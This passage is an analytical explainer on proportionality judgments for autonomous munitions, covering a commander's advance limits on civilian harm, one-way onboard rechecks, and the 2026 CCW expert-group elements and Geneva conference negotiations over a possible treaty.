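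The commander knew at 02:00 that the raid would be over by 10:00. By the ICRC's standard, she failed in her duty when she activated the munition, because she allowed strikes that she could have foreseen would be disproportionate. That is true even if the munition finds the vehicle in an empty field at 03:00. But if a ceasefire that she could not have foreseen began at 03:00, she would be at fault only if she heard of it and could have called the munition off.

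She could have avoided the problem by ordering the munition to shut down at 04:00. It would need only a clock to follow that order, and nobody would have to reconsider the radar's value. But a radar found at 04:10 would survive, even if it stood in a field and could threaten tomorrow's aircraft.

She could also have programmed the limit to fall from six deaths to one at 04:00. Homayounnejad, whom Zając quotes, suggests programming such changes, for instance to reflect how many other targets an army has already destroyed. The commander would still have made both judgments herself. But a fixed timetable fails if the air force postpones the raid, and adding an entry for every such possibility would require the rulebook that McDowell thought nobody could complete.

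The munition could instead work out the radar's new value from aircraft movements and radio reports. But then the software, rather than the commander, would be judging proportionality, because the value it gives the radar determines how many residents may die in the attack.

So a munition can run a recheck on board without taking over the commander's judgment, as long as the recheck can't raise the limit on civilian deaths. If the munition checks the time, counts the people nearby and can only lower the limit or hold fire, it never kills more people than the commander accepted. If it can also raise the limit, for example because it detects bombers preparing for another raid, residents may die because of a valuation that no person made. A munition that can only become more cautious will forgo some lawful strikes, but the law allows it to hold fire.

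Even a one-way recheck depends on the commander thinking of the right things to check, such as whether the radar crew are rescuing residents. Someone who holds the judgment-based account might accept her decision covering three streets for two hours as a judgment of the particular case, since she could look at pictures of each building and ask who lived there. Setting a fixed limit on civilian harm for every radar in a sector over several days is much closer to making a general rule.

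### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The Protocol does not specify how many hours ahead a commander may judge, or how large an area at once. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, argues that IHL itself needs adjusting to govern the use of autonomous weapons, since he considers a ban unlikely. He thinks legal scholars have written extensively about whether these weapons can comply with the existing rules and whether treaties should restrict them, but too little about how the rules might have to change. He focuses on proportionality because applying it takes "complex, contextual, and sophisticated judgment".

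The main rule in the United States is a Department of Defense policy, Directive 3000.09. Hammerton, in *LAWS Need Laws*, quotes its requirement that the design of such weapons let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgment when they use force. Hammerton thinks this leaves autonomous weapons only minimally regulated.

The word "appropriate" in the directive, like "excessive" in the Protocol, leaves the amount to be settled case by case. The clause does not require a person to approve each target, and it could hardly do so for weapons that by definition select their own. A commander who judged six situations before launch could argue that she had exercised an appropriate level of judgment, and so could one who set a single limit on acceptable civilian harm for a whole sector.

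### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members work through a Group of Governmental Experts, which decides by consensus. In a 2019 report quoted by the ICRC, the group affirmed that "human judgement is essential" for armies to use these weapons lawfully.

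From 2024 to 2026 the GGE on LAWS drafted elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". No part of the draft had consensus until the whole text did. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the text.

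The phrase had changed by then. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the initial wording of the relevant paragraph but accepted the new wording, "control and human judgment", because the text made clear that people exercise the control. Without that clarification, a reader could have argued from the new word order that a machine could supply the control and a person only the judgment.

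The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements it had produced at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and specify how people exercise that control and judgment. They also include measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

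A Japanese news site, 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026), gives more detail in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and states should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should be able to stop or disable the weapons as far as feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators' tendency to trust machines too much.

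These limits cover several of the same subjects as the ICRC's but are much looser. "Suitably" limiting the duration might mean two hours to one army and two days to another. The elements, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes them, do not confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or rule out price tags. The ICRC complained in a paper for the November conference that the group had reaffirmed general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit or restrict. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not make it into the final text.

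Governments also disagree about what the clause on judgment requires. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading, a commander who judges before launch can satisfy the clause. At the preparatory meeting, Russia called human control important for complying with the law but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state. Austria said a few delegations had proposed major changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations.

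### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the elements. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to move on to negotiating an instrument. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

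Support for a binding treaty was narrower, though still broad. In August, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By the middle of the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The United States proposed a non-binding document instead, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians when armies used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had likewise told the preparatory meeting that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions and that the weapons could reduce harm.

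But that flexibility also lets a government loosen a non-binding rule when the rule becomes inconvenient. The Pentagon, for example, dropped its casualty cut-offs without needing any other state's consent.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the opposite, a new protocol negotiated to a deadline. They argued that states could settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiations instead of going through the same discussions again. Nihon Jiji Shimbun compares the proposals with what the conference adopted:

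| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| A further proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted by the conference | An instrument whose legal nature is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

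The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. It endorsed the September elements and gave the expert group two years to elaborate an instrument, though its decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group will consider how existing law applies to the weapons, what would help states to comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will then recommend whether the members should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

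This is more than the group's previous mandate, which was only to formulate elements. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was still open. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity and repeated its call for a binding treaty. Anews also quoted Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, as saying that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk".

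The experts work by consensus, so a single government can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could go to the General Assembly instead, where a majority is enough. They might get stricter limits there, such as a maximum duration or a ban on use near civilians, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. The five governments that voted against the October resolution would probably stay out, and their commanders could still make the proportionality judgment as far in advance as their own rules allowed.
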